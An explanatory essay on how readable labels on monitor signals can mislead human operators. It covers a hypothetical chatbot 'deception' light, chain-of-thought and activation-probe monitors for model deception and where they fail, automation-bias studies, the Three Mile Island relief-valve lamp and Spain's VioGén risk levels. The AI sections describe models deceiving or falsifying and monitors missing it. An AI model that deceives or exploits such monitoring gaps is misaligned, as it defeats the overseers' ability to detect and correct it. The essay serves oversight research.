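# When readable labels on safety monitor signals mislead human operators

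## What a label on a monitor signal promises

A safety monitor is a device or program that tracks the state of another system and displays it to the people responsible for it. Power stations, hospitals, police forces and AI companies all use them. The measurement is usually technical, such as a voltage, a score between 0 and 1, or a list of numbers from inside a neural network. Few people could act on that alone, so somebody gives it a name, such as "valve open", "low risk" or "deception", and in practice people read the name rather than the measurement.

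A label on a monitor signal implies that the measurement represents the thing named. The display looks the same whether or not anyone has checked that it does. Engineers and psychologists have for decades studied how people respond to such displays, notably in aviation and nuclear power. The question has come up again with AI models, because researchers can now read many quantities from inside a model and label them automatically.

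### A light named "deception"

Suppose a company wants to know when its chatbot lies to customers. An engineer writes a program that computes a number for each conversation. When the number passes a threshold, a reviewer's screen shows a light labeled "deception".

The number behind the light is a monitor signal, a measured quantity shown to a person so they can judge whether a system is safe. The word under the light is the label. The reviewer is the operator, the person who reads the signals and can act on them or against them. An override is a decision to act against what the monitor indicates. The reviewer overrides the monitor by letting the conversation continue after the light comes on, or by stopping the chatbot while the light is off because something in the transcript looks wrong.

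Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe the operator's job in similar terms in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight. Monitoring means comparing a system's behaviour with a benchmark, and intervening means acting when the comparison reveals a risk, for instance by correcting an output or halting a process. To intervene, they write, an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise when action is necessary and the control to carry it out. Labels affect the understanding, so a reviewer who has a working stop button but a misleading label may still use the button at the wrong time.

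A label is validated when someone has tested it against independent cases of the thing it names, in the conditions where operators will use it. The cases are independent if the testers identified the deceptive conversations without using the signal, for example by comparing the chatbot's statements with the records available to it. If they choose their examples by looking at which conversations triggered the signal, the test is circular. The conditions matter because the lies a chatbot tells on request in a laboratory may look quite different from the ones it tells customers.

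Testing the label comes down to four separate questions:

- Does the light come on only when the chatbot is deceiving someone?
- Does it come on whenever the chatbot is deceiving someone?
- Over what range of conversations do those two answers hold?
- Does the quantity behind the light help to produce the deception, or does it merely accompany it?

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't help much with the others. A warning light that came on once a year, always for a real lie, would raise no false alarms but would miss almost every lie. If the light were always on, it would miss none, but it would be useless for telling when there was a lie.

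### One thousand conversations

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 conversations are deceptive and that the monitor performs as it did in testing, flagging 90% of deceptive conversations and 5% of honest ones. It flags 18 of the 20 deceptive conversations and 49 of the 980 honest ones, so 18 of its 67 flags, or 27%, are correct. A flag therefore raises the probability of deception from 2% to 27%. That is useful information, but a reviewer who treats the label "deception" as a verdict will be wrong about nearly three in four flagged conversations. The absence of a flag is also useful, because only 2 of the 933 unflagged conversations are deceptive, which lowers the probability from 2% to 0.2%.

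Now suppose the lies in actual use differ from the lies in the test, and the monitor catches only 30% of them.

| | Catches 90% of lies | Catches 30% of lies |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 67 | 55 |
| Flags that are right | 18 (27%) | 6 (11%) |
| Conversations without a flag | 933 | 945 |
| Lies among them | 2 (0.2%) | 14 (1.5%) |

The absence of a flag now lowers the risk of a lie only from 2% to about 1.5%, which is little reassurance, yet the label on the light is the same in both cases. The reviewer would also have trouble noticing the change from the flags alone, since the number of false alarms stays at 49 and the total number of flags drops only from 67 to 55. The 12 additional missed lies are among the unflagged cases, which nobody reviews.

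The arithmetic is Bayes' rule. Write *p* for the share of conversations that are deceptive, *s* for the share of lies the monitor catches (its recall) and *f* for the share of honest conversations it flags. Then

risk after a flag = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

risk after silence = *p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on *p* as well as on the monitor. The better version of this monitor has a precision of 95% on a test set in which half the conversations are deceptive, but only 27% in use, where 2% of them are.

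These rates are plausible. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety document published with the model in 2025, describes a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the working text the model writes before it answers. The monitor flagged deception in about 2.1% of responses from gpt-5-thinking and about 4.8% from an earlier model, o3. OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84%. If both figures carried over to ordinary use, 1,000 gpt-5-thinking responses would produce about 21 flags, 17 of them correct, and the monitor would miss about 3 other deceptive responses. But the estimates come from an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations, and precision depends on the proportion that are deceptive.

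The label also covered behavior that an outside reader might not expect. gpt-5-thinking was more "deceptive" than o3 in one category, where it left out citations that its instructions required. In many of those cases there was nothing relevant to cite.

### Signals from inside a language model

An operator can read a chain of thought because it is text. Other monitors work on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a neural network computes while it processes an input. These numbers determine what the model writes next. Engineers can record them as the model runs, but a reader can't interpret them on their own.

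The simplest way to get a signal from a model's activations is a linear probe, a weighted sum whose weights a researcher fits on examples of honest and deceptive text. A probe can do extremely well in tests even when it is unclear what it detects. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on a small model's honest and false answers about 12 geography facts, which then separated honest from false answers about science and history without error. This could mean that the probe detects lying in general, but the false answers shared a template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned only the template's surface features. If so, it would also flag an honest sentence in the same form.

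The usual summary score, the AUROC, makes it easy to overestimate how often a light comes on when it should. The AUROC is the chance that a random deceptive case scores higher than a random honest one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that looks for falsification by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. But a light also needs a threshold score at which it turns on. With the threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns would trigger it, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. A developer could therefore truthfully report an AUROC of 0.979 for a light that, at the 1% setting, misses about four in five runs containing falsification.

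Range is a particular problem for the label "deception" because the word covers so many things. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single all-purpose probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, whereas choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight would have improved it by 0.108. They advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception they fear and match probes to those. On that advice, an accurate label for most such signals would be much narrower than "deception". Monitors that read text have the same weakness. According to the GPT-5.5 system card, when OpenAI removed a category of misbehaviour from its monitor's instructions, fewer than half of the cases that had reached the level people mainly review still did so.

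A probe starts from a concept that a researcher has chosen. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work the other way round. An SAE is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a few active items from a large learned dictionary. Each item is a feature, active on some inputs and silent on others, and the hope is that the inputs which activate it have something recognisable in common. (In a decision model, by contrast, a "feature" is one input variable, such as age.)

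A model represents more things than it has numbers to hold them, so the same numbers are used for several things at once. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reproduced this overlap in experiments and found that an SAE can partly undo it.

Features don't come with names, so another language model usually names each one after reading texts that activate it, a procedure with its own scoring methods. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) instead looks at the output words that a feature makes more likely. Checking either kind of name requires independent knowledge of when the named thing is present. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) gets that knowledge by building artificial data with 16,384 known features, then counting how often the features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns are active at the right times. Real language models have no list of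 known features to check against. Getting the same score on every run doesn't make up for this, because the score can consistently measure the wrong thing.

A feature can also match its target closely without affecting what the network does. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* compared the features an SAE had found with the ones it should have found, then tested whether the matching features affected the network's behavior. Up to 77% of them had no effect in a poor SAE, compared with 9% in an excellent one. Even in the excellent SAE, some of the features with no effect matched their targets almost perfectly.

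How much this matters depends on what the operator wants to do. A warning signal only needs to correlate reliably with deception, just as a smoke alarm is useful even though smoke does not cause the fire. However, a correlation with no causal link behind it is more likely to break on unfamiliar inputs. An operator who wants to stop the deception by turning the feature down needs a feature that helps cause it. Otherwise, turning it down removes the warning while the chatbot keeps lying.

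### Automation bias

None of this would do much harm if operators checked every conversation themselves. But they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output and discount evidence against it. This bias takes two forms. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when the reviewer shuts down an honest conversation because the monitor flagged it. An error of omission is missing something the system did not flag, as when the reviewer allows a lie because the monitor gave no warning. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) traces this distinction to the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues.

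A related term, overreliance, means following a system's output when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that overreliance is a behavior, whereas trust is a feeling. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. People also make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms are a common cause. The imaginary reviewer has good reason to start ignoring the light, since 49 of every 67 flags are false alarms.

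Researchers measure errors of commission by asking people to judge a case alone, then showing them wrong advice and counting how often they give up a correct judgement. The medical literature calls each reversal a negative consultation. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, did this with 28 pathology experts. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test.

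Of the 560 estimates made with AI help, 67 crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI. In 29 of these, the AI corrected a mistake. In the other 38, a correct judgement became wrong, which is the reported 7% rate of automation bias. The AI still helped on average. Without time pressure, the typical distance from the true value fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. A ten-second countdown did not change the number of correct judgements that became wrong, which was 19 with it and 19 without, but the resulting estimates were off by 27.8 points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it.

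The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including the many where the AI was right and no such error could occur, so it understates how often an expert gives way when the advice is wrong. However, nobody repeated the task without the AI, and estimates of tumour cells made by eye are known to vary a lot, so some of the 38 experts' reversals might have happened anyway.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far people moved. Their index is

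|final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

which is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. An expert who first says 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. The average was 0.51. Going halfway is not foolish in itself, since averaging two independent estimates is often the best one can do. The worrying part is that the experts still moved towards the AI when its estimates were poor, if less so. More experienced experts moved less.

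The choice of denominator also matters in a military experiment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and then kept or changed their answer. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Among only the trials where the advice was wrong, the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2%. Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, so this was the more common error in this task, although some of it may have been confidence in a first answer.

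Effects were far larger in other experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the product some credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. On those 12, the least experienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%.

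Some studies find no automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies with evidence of it and four without. All four had experts doing tasks from their own work. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly, and the evidence was much weaker where experts did familiar work. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that much of the reported bias comes from a lack of incentive, which is probably part of the explanation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cite an experiment with 2,784 people who corrected an AI's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort. But expertise seems to reduce the bias rather than eliminate it, since wrong advice still swayed the pathologists and radiologists, who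 were experts doing familiar work.

This evidence has a large gap when applied to the light named "deception". Counting reversals captures only errors of commission, and Kahn and colleagues state that their design could not detect omissions. An unlit light makes omissions more likely. Measuring them would require planting lies that the monitor misses and comparing how many of them operators find with and without the light.

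These experiments also mostly vary whether the advice is right, not how it is worded. The aircraft study is a partial exception. It described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases after advice from the first kind and 4.6% after advice from the second, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and preferring a tested system would be sensible outside the experiment. But the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the advisers described as extensively tested were no more accurate than the others.

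## The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a control-room lamp misled trained operators during an emergency at the Three Mile Island nuclear station in Pennsylvania. About half of a reactor's core melted in the accident. The lamp was working, but its label referred to the position of a valve, while its circuit measured something else.

The reactor heated water under high pressure and pumped it through steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply of water to drive a turbine. A tank connected to the reactor, the pressurizer, kept the pressure steady with a cushion of steam above its water. A pilot-operated relief valve (PORV) at the top of the tank opened if the pressure rose too far, letting steam out through a drain pipe, and was supposed to close when the pressure fell. If it stuck open, operators could stop the flow by closing the block valve, a second valve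 in the same line.

At about 4 a.m. the pumps supplying the steam generators stopped, and the reactor's water began to heat up. According to the preliminary timeline in *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent plant owners eight days later, the PORV opened within 3 to 6 seconds, at 2,255 pounds per square inch (psi). The reactor then shut down automatically and the pressure dropped. The PORV should have closed at 2,205 psi, 12 to 15 seconds after the start, but it stuck open, and the reactor lost cooling water through it for more than two hours.

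### What the lamp measured

A solenoid, a coil that acts as a magnet when it has power, operates the PORV. Power to the solenoid opens a small pilot valve, and the resulting change in pressure opens the main valve. Cutting the power should let both close. The lamp was on the solenoid's circuit, so it was lit only when the solenoid had power. According to its label, a lit lamp meant that the valve was open, so operators took a dark lamp to mean that it was closed.

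Sources differ on what the lamp was wired to show. The President's Commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, wrote in its 1979 narrative that the lamp showed that the power that opened the valve had gone off, but in its findings that the lamp showed only that a signal to close had been sent. Marsh (2023), in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*, also refers to a "command to close". These descriptions are equivalent for this valve, because removing the power was the command to close. Rosztoczy (2019), in *Root causes of the Three Mile Island accident*, writes that the lamp showed whether the block valve had received a signal to close. This conflicts with the Commission's account, which is the better authority. But Rosztoczy, a former NRC manager, agrees that nothing in the control room directly showed the PORV's position.

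The lamp therefore showed the valve's commanded state, which is what the controls had ordered it to do, although the label implied a measured state, which is what a sensor at the valve would have detected. The two states match as long as the valve responds correctly to commands.

| Solenoid | Valve | Lamp | Label's meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power on | Open | Lit | Right |
| Power on | Stuck closed | Lit | Wrong |
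| Power off | Closed | Dark | Right |
| Power off | Stuck open | Dark | Wrong |

Bayes' rule makes the problem plain. Let *q* be the probability that the valve sticks open after its power goes off. The lamp is dark in that case, and it is also dark if the valve closes properly, so

probability of a stuck valve, given a dark lamp = *q* × 1 / (*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 1) = *q*

The lamp going dark should not have changed anyone's estimate of whether the valve had stuck. It ruled out a different fault, in which the controls kept sending power to the solenoid. In ordinary operation, the lamp would have matched the valve every time, and each match would have seemed to confirm the label, although only a stuck valve could test the label.

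### The readings that disagreed

Because the lamp was dark, the operators concluded that the valve had closed and that no water was escaping through it. Any sign of a leak therefore needed another explanation. They saw such signs within minutes and had plausible explanations for some of them.

The most direct sign of an open PORV was the temperature of the drain pipe, which the open valve would keep hot. One of the plant's emergency procedures gave 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, recalled readings of around 230°F, and the recorded data went as high as 285°F. But operators told the President's Commission that the pipe usually ran hot because a valve had been leaking slightly. Zewe also knew that the PORV had just opened and expected the pipe to take time to cool. Both explanations were reasonable for the first few minutes. They became less so as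 the pipe stayed hot, but the crew believed the valve was closed and had little reason to keep checking.

Pressure was also falling. When it reached 1,600 psi after two minutes, the emergency high-pressure injection pumps started automatically, adding water to the reactor. Meanwhile, the water level in the pressurizer was rising, which seemed to show that the reactor had too much water. The crew relied on the level and, according to the NRC, shut down one injection pump after about four and a half minutes and a second after about ten and a half.

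Other evidence came from the containment building around the reactor. A pump in its sump, the low point where leaked water collects, started seven and a half minutes into the accident. At 15 minutes, the PORV was still discharging into its collection tank, and the tank's safety disk burst. The gauges for that tank were on a panel behind the main console, where operators could not see them from their usual positions. Rosztoczy adds unusual neutron readings, vibrating coolant pumps, and rising temperature and pressure in the containment building. He argues that any of these could have drawn attention to the PORV.

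The crew missed the leak for so long partly because of automation bias, in this case an error of omission. Edward Frederick, one of the operators, later testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing the block valve. The crew closed it 2 hours and 22 minutes after the accident began, according to the President's Commission. By then the core had been overheating for some time.

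### Why the plant had a lamp

A year earlier, the same valve had opened when it should have stayed shut. In the memo *Three Mile Island 2, Pressurizer Relief Valve Control System*, NRC inspector Sternberg (1978) reported that an electrical failure had cut power to the PORV's control circuit, which opened the valve. He asked for an urgent review of the design at Three Mile Island and at other Babcock & Wilcox plants. He noted that the valve did not appear to be "safety-related," the class of equipment subject to the NRC's strictest requirements, even though a single faulty control signal could open it and drain coolant.

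The utility added the lamp after this event, as a sensible response to the fault that had just occurred. A lamp on the solenoid should light when the control circuit wrongly signals the valve to open, which reveals the error. However, it could not reveal a valve that failed to respond to a correct signal.

Rosztoczy reports that PORVs at Babcock & Wilcox plants had failed in this second way, by not closing, seven times before the eighth failure at Three Mile Island. By his count, that was more than ten times the number at reactors of other designs. Babcock & Wilcox reactors responded quickly to disturbances, so their PORVs opened more often and had more chances to stick. The order for the valve also omitted the requirement that it close after water, or a mixture of water and steam, had passed through it. After the accident, its manufacturer said it was not qualified to do so.

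The designers did not class the PORV as safety-related because an operator could close the block valve if the PORV stuck open. But this would work only if the operator knew that the PORV was stuck. According to Rosztoczy, the block valve needed either a reliable automatic closing system or a reliable position indicator in the control room, and the plant had neither. The lamp looked like the missing indicator, which made the gap in the safety case harder to notice.

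### What the operators had learned

Neither the operators' training nor the simulator covered a PORV that stayed open after its lamp went out, because the plant's safety analysis did not include a stuck-open PORV. The smallest leak the designers typically analyzed was about 0.1 square feet, or 14 square inches, while the PORV's opening was about 2 square inches. Designers assumed that smaller leaks would be less serious, but according to Rosztoczy, later analysis showed the opposite for very small ones.

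The written procedures gave the operators little help in checking the lamp. Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*, studied the first 150 minutes of the accident for the NRC. They built a full-size mock-up of the control panels from 280 photographs and had the crew walk through their actions. They judged the procedures "grossly deficient" for diagnosing a PORV failure. The loss-of-coolant procedure listed a rapid, continuing fall in pressurizer level among its symptoms, but the operators saw the level rise. The instructions for a stuck-open PORV were in a different procedure, under "Pressurizer System Failure", where a crew looking up a leak would not have found them.

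Labels were a problem across the control room. On three sections of one panel, covering the reactor coolant, the pressurizer and the secondary system, the labels failed to meet 68% of the applicable design criteria. Operators had made 800 changes to the labels, which shows that they noticed bad ones and tried to fix them. However, a clear label on the wrong measurement is harder to catch than an ambiguous one, because it causes operators no difficulty until it misleads them. The investigators also found that neither Three Mile Island nor the two plants they compared it with, Calvert Cliffs and Oconee, had tested how operators performed with the panels before opening.

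### How much the label explains

A lamp that showed the valve's actual position would very probably have prevented the damage. Operators would have seen within the first minute that the PORV was open when it should have been closed, and they had a switch for the block valve. But the lamp doesn't explain why the crew turned off the injection pumps, and the President's Commission found that if they had left the pumps running, the accident would have been minor even with the PORV stuck open.

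The main reason for that was the water level. Operators could not see directly how much water was in the reactor, so they were trained to judge it from the level in the pressurizer. This usually works, because the pressurizer is normally the only part of the system with a steam space. But with a leak at the top of the pressurizer, water flowed toward the opening while steam formed in the reactor, so the pressurizer level rose as the total amount of water fell. A U-shaped bend in the connecting pipe made this worse by keeping steam out of the pressurizer, where it would have lowered the level.

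Unlike the lamp, the pressurizer's level gauge was labeled accurately, but people had learned to infer the wrong thing from it. They had also learned to fear a pressurizer full of water, because they would lose control of the pressure without its steam cushion. One operating procedure limited the level to 385 inches and, as Malone and colleagues note, made no exception for emergencies.

The level reading explains why operators at Three Mile Island stopped replacing the lost water, and the lamp helps explain why the leak continued. An earlier accident helps separate these two causes. In September 1977, a PORV stuck open at Davis-Besse, a Babcock & Wilcox plant in Ohio. Operators there also cut back water injection because the pressurizer level was rising, but they discovered the open valve after about 20 minutes and closed the block valve. The reactor suffered no damage. The comparison is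 imperfect because Davis-Besse was running at only 9% power, so its core produced much less heat. Still, cutting back injection did little harm when the leak ended early.

Alarms made both errors harder to correct. More than 100 went off in the first few minutes, without any order of priority, and the operator Craig Faust told the President's Commission that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel. The crew also faced a second fault, closed valves that blocked the emergency water supply to the steam generators until the crew opened them after eight minutes. Rosztoczy suggests that this fault may have helped the PORV to stick by sending a heavier flow through it, though he notes that the literature has not examined the possibility.

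Investigators weighed these causes differently. The President's Commission concluded that operators' actions had turned the incident into a serious accident, but it listed training, procedures, control-room design and the failure to learn from earlier incidents among the reasons for those actions. Malone and colleagues emphasized the equipment, procedures and training, and concluded that the errors were not due to deficiencies in the operators. Rosztoczy considers the PORV's classification and the missing safety analysis to be the root causes. These accounts are compatible, and the lamp is not the sole cause in any of them. The lamp contributed by making the one fault that operators could have fixed with a single switch appear to be already fixed.

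### Measuring the valve itself

The first changes were to how operators used their existing instruments. In early April the NRC ordered owners of Babcock & Wilcox plants to teach operators not to rely on pressurizer level alone. NRC's *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979), issued on April 14 for Westinghouse reactors, added a general rule that operators should not base a decision on one indication when others are available to confirm it. Plants also had to list the readings that could reveal an open PORV, such as drain-pipe temperature and the pressure in the discharge tank, and instruct operators to close the block valve if the PORV failed to close.

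The bulletin's list of useful readings also included "valve position indication", but it didn't distinguish indicators that measure the valve's position from those that show the command sent to it. An operator with a lamp like the one at Three Mile Island could have counted it as one of the confirming readings. Checking several instruments helps only if they don't all depend on the same assumption, and the label doesn't show whether they do.

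Besides retraining, the NRC's bulletin required some Westinghouse plants to change their automatic settings so that low pressurizer pressure alone would start the emergency injection pumps. Those plants had started injection only when the pressurizer's pressure and water level were both low. That combination would have been a poor test for a leak at Three Mile Island, where the pressure fell while the level rose.

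The lasting change to the indicator came through the NRC's action plan for the industry. Item II.D.3 of the NRC's *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements* covers "relief and safety valve position indication". US regulations now call for control rooms to have a direct indication of whether these valves are open or closed. The NRC accepted either a reliable device for detecting the valve's position or a reliable measurement of flow in the discharge pipe. Many plants chose acoustic sensors, which pick up the sound of fluid rushing through the valve.

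Engineers could have shown the valve's actual position with existing technology. The Calvert Cliffs plant, from the same period, generally used limit switches, which respond to a component's physical position, and lights that warned when something was out of tolerance. A lamp showing the command sent to the valve is still useful beside a position indicator, because a disagreement between the two shows that the valve has not responded. A flow sensor can also detect coolant leaking past a damaged valve seat, when a switch on the valve's moving parts could still show "closed".

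## Risk levels in Spain's domestic violence system

A risk label is harder to check than the label on the lamp at Three Mile Island. Anyone who could have seen the relief valve there would have known that the lamp's label was wrong. If police rate a woman as "low risk" and her former partner attacks her a month later, the rating may still have been right, because a low risk is not zero. Checking the label requires looking at many cases and deciding how often violence can follow a "low" rating before the label is inaccurate.

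VioGén is a computer system that Spain's interior ministry, the Ministerio del Interior, launched in 2007 to track men's violence against their current or former partners. Police use it everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems. By January 2025 they had carried out more than 7.1 million risk assessments, according to the ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which sets out the current rules. Each assessment assigns the woman a named risk level. Until 2025 there were five: *no apreciado* (usually "unappreciated" or "negligible" in English), low, medium, high and extreme.

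### From 35 answers to a level

When a woman reports a man, an officer fills in a form with 35 risk indicators. They include whether he used a weapon, has shown extreme jealousy or has threatened suicide, and whether she has recently told him she wants to leave. The officer marks each one as present, absent or unknown. According to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), an outside study by an organisation that examines the social effects of technology, VioGén then adds up a fixed weight for every indicator that is present:

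score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₃₅*x*₃₅

Each *x* is 1 if the indicator is present and 0 otherwise. The weights *w* are larger for indicators that were more closely linked to repeat violence in past cases.

On this description, an unknown adds nothing to the score, just like an absent indicator. A low score can therefore mean the man shows few signs of danger, or that the police know little about him. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, a reprint of a 2024 New York Times investigation, describes a woman called Luz whom VioGén repeatedly rated low risk. She had been too afraid and ashamed to tell officers everything. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her level rose to extreme.

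Cut-off scores turn the sum into a level. In an earlier version of the form, the maximum score was about 77. Scores up to 9.4 counted as unappreciated, up to 21.9 as low, up to 34.7 as medium and up to 45.3 as high. Eticas reports that the developers chose these cut-offs so that the first would miss few women who would suffer further violence, most serious cases would land in the upper levels, and the size of the groups would fit the resources available for protection. The labels therefore depend partly on police budgets, and a woman rated "low" might have been rated "medium" for the same answers if more officers had been available.

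Resources influenced where VioGén's developers set the cut-offs, but according to the ministry the cut-offs do not move as the system runs, and VioGén does not use machine learning. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim on Eticas' summary page, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, that the system gives out only as many "extreme" ratings as resources allow.

Since 2019 a second calculation has looked for signs that the man might kill. It can raise the level automatically and alert judges and prosecutors. Each level then brings compulsory police measures, on top of those for the levels below it. Under the 2025 rules, the main ones are:

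| Level | Police measures | Next routine review |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Safety advice, emergency numbers, contact by phone or in person | Within 60 days, or 90 if no court measures are in force |
| Medium | Interview in person, occasional patrols at her home and workplace | Within 30 days |
| High | Frequent random checks on the man's movements, request for electronic monitoring | Within 7 days |
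| Extreme | Permanent protection in person, intensive tracking of the man | Within 72 hours |

Officers may raise the level if they know of a danger the form does not capture, but they may not lower it. This guards against an officer who plays down a woman's report. It also means that the officer is the main safeguard when the form sets the level too low.

### A correct ranking with a misleading name

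According to ministry figures reported by The Star, about 8% of women at the lowest level, "negligible", reported further harm, compared with about 14% at the low level. The two levels are in the right order, but few people would call a risk of about one in twelve negligible.

A ranking is correct if women at higher levels suffer repeat violence more often than women at lower levels, but a level's name also suggests roughly how often they suffer it. The ranking would have been equally correct, and the names the same, if the two rates had been 0.8% and 1.4%, or 40% and 70%. Yet "negligible" would be an absurd name for a level at which 40% of women suffer repeat violence, though a fair one if 0.8% do.

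The usual measure of performance, the AUROC (called the AUC in studies of VioGén), can't detect a misleading level name because it depends only on the order of the scores. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) reports AUCs between 0.658 and 0.8 from a 2017 study by the ministry's researchers and concludes that the system works. A later study, *Protocol for the police gender violence risk assessment (VPR4.0)* (2019), followed 7,147 new complaints for 320 days and found an AUC of 0.62, where 0.5 would be guessing.

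The same study allows a rough estimate of how reassuring a low score should be. Police recorded further violence in 14.3% of the cases. VioGén had put 79% of these above the study's dividing line, but also 65% of the cases without further violence. By Bayes' rule, the risk for a woman below the line was

0.143 × 0.21 / (0.143 × 0.21 + 0.857 × 0.35) = 9.1%

For women who scored above the cutoff, the risk was 16.9%. A low score reduced a woman's estimated risk from about 14% to 9%. That difference could help an officer with 20 new cases decide whom to visit first, but it offers the woman little reassurance.

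These rates have two weaknesses. Women at higher levels get more protection, which should prevent some attacks and make the ranking look less accurate than it is. Police also count only the violence they hear about, and in a national survey that Eticas cites, 21.7% of women who had suffered such violence had reported it. Women who have already gone to the police may be more willing to go again, but the true rate of further harm at the lowest level is probably still above 8%.

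The name was more misleading in English than in Spanish. *No apreciado* literally means that no risk was observed, which describes the result of the assessment. The English translation "negligible" describes the danger itself, and StopVAW's *Spain* (2025), a brief notice about the system, calls the level "no risk". Even so, a frightened woman or a busy judge could easily take the Spanish to mean the same as the English.

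The official definition was also wrong. The ministry defined the lowest level as the risk in the general population, without specific additional factors. According to Eticas' figures, the number of cases on file grew by about 48,000 in 2021, in a country with some 20 million women over 16, or roughly one new case per 400 women. This estimate is crude because it leaves out deleted cases and two regions have their own systems. Even so, the general rate was well below 1% a year, while the 2019 study implies about 9% in less than a year for women with low scores.

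The system's developers, González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, wrote in *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (2018) that a prediction of violence should cover a definite period, indicate severity and express its certainty as a probability. The label "low" does none of these. It doesn't even specify whether the risk is of another assault or of death, which is much less likely. According to the ministry, former or current partners have killed about 0.03% of the women in the system since 2007. "Negligible" might be an acceptable description of that risk, but not of the risk of another assault.

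### Fifty-five of 98

Reporters examined judicial reviews published between 2010 and 2022 that gave the VioGén risk levels of 98 women killed by their partners. VioGén had rated 55 of the women, or 56%, as being at negligible or low risk.

This 56% can't be read as an error rate without knowing how many women were at each level. In 2021, according to Eticas, 45.3% of active cases were at the lowest level and 41.8% at the low level, 87% in all. (These figures cover all cases police were following at the time, including women whose level had fallen since they first reported, so they don't mean that police turned 45% of women away as safe.) If the levels were unrelated to killings, about 85 of the 98 women would have been at the bottom two levels. Only 55 were, and the other 43 were at the higher levels, which held 13% of cases.

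Per case, killings were therefore about five times as common at the upper levels. This is only an estimate, because the killings span many years and a woman's level changes over time, but it suggests that the ranking carried some information about lethal violence. A smaller sample gives no sign that the levels helped. A leaked judicial document from 2014, described by AlgorithmWatch, showed that 14 of 15 women killed that year after reporting the man had been at the two lowest levels. That is 93%, almost the same as the 94% of active cases at those levels in 2015.

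The critics are still right that most of the 98 women were at levels that brought little protection, because a small risk across a very large group can produce more deaths than a high risk in a small one. Better names for the levels would not change this arithmetic, but they might stop people from treating the large group as safe.

The ministry objects to using these deaths at all. It told reporters that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and that in others the killer was a different partner. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who has advised on VioGén from the beginning, argues that it should be judged on new assaults because killings are too rare to predict. That is a reasonable standard for the calculation, but critics note that the Istanbul Convention, a European treaty on violence against women, requires Spain to reduce the risk of death as well.

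Eticas identified 71 women killed between 2003 and 2021 who had reported their partners but received no police protection. This is weaker evidence about the risk levels, because the count begins four years before VioGén did and Eticas had no access to the system's data, so it inferred errors from the lack of protection. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who helped to create VioGén and leads the ministry's research on gender violence, dismissed the audit because it lacked that data. But the ministry has refused to allow an independent audit that would use it.

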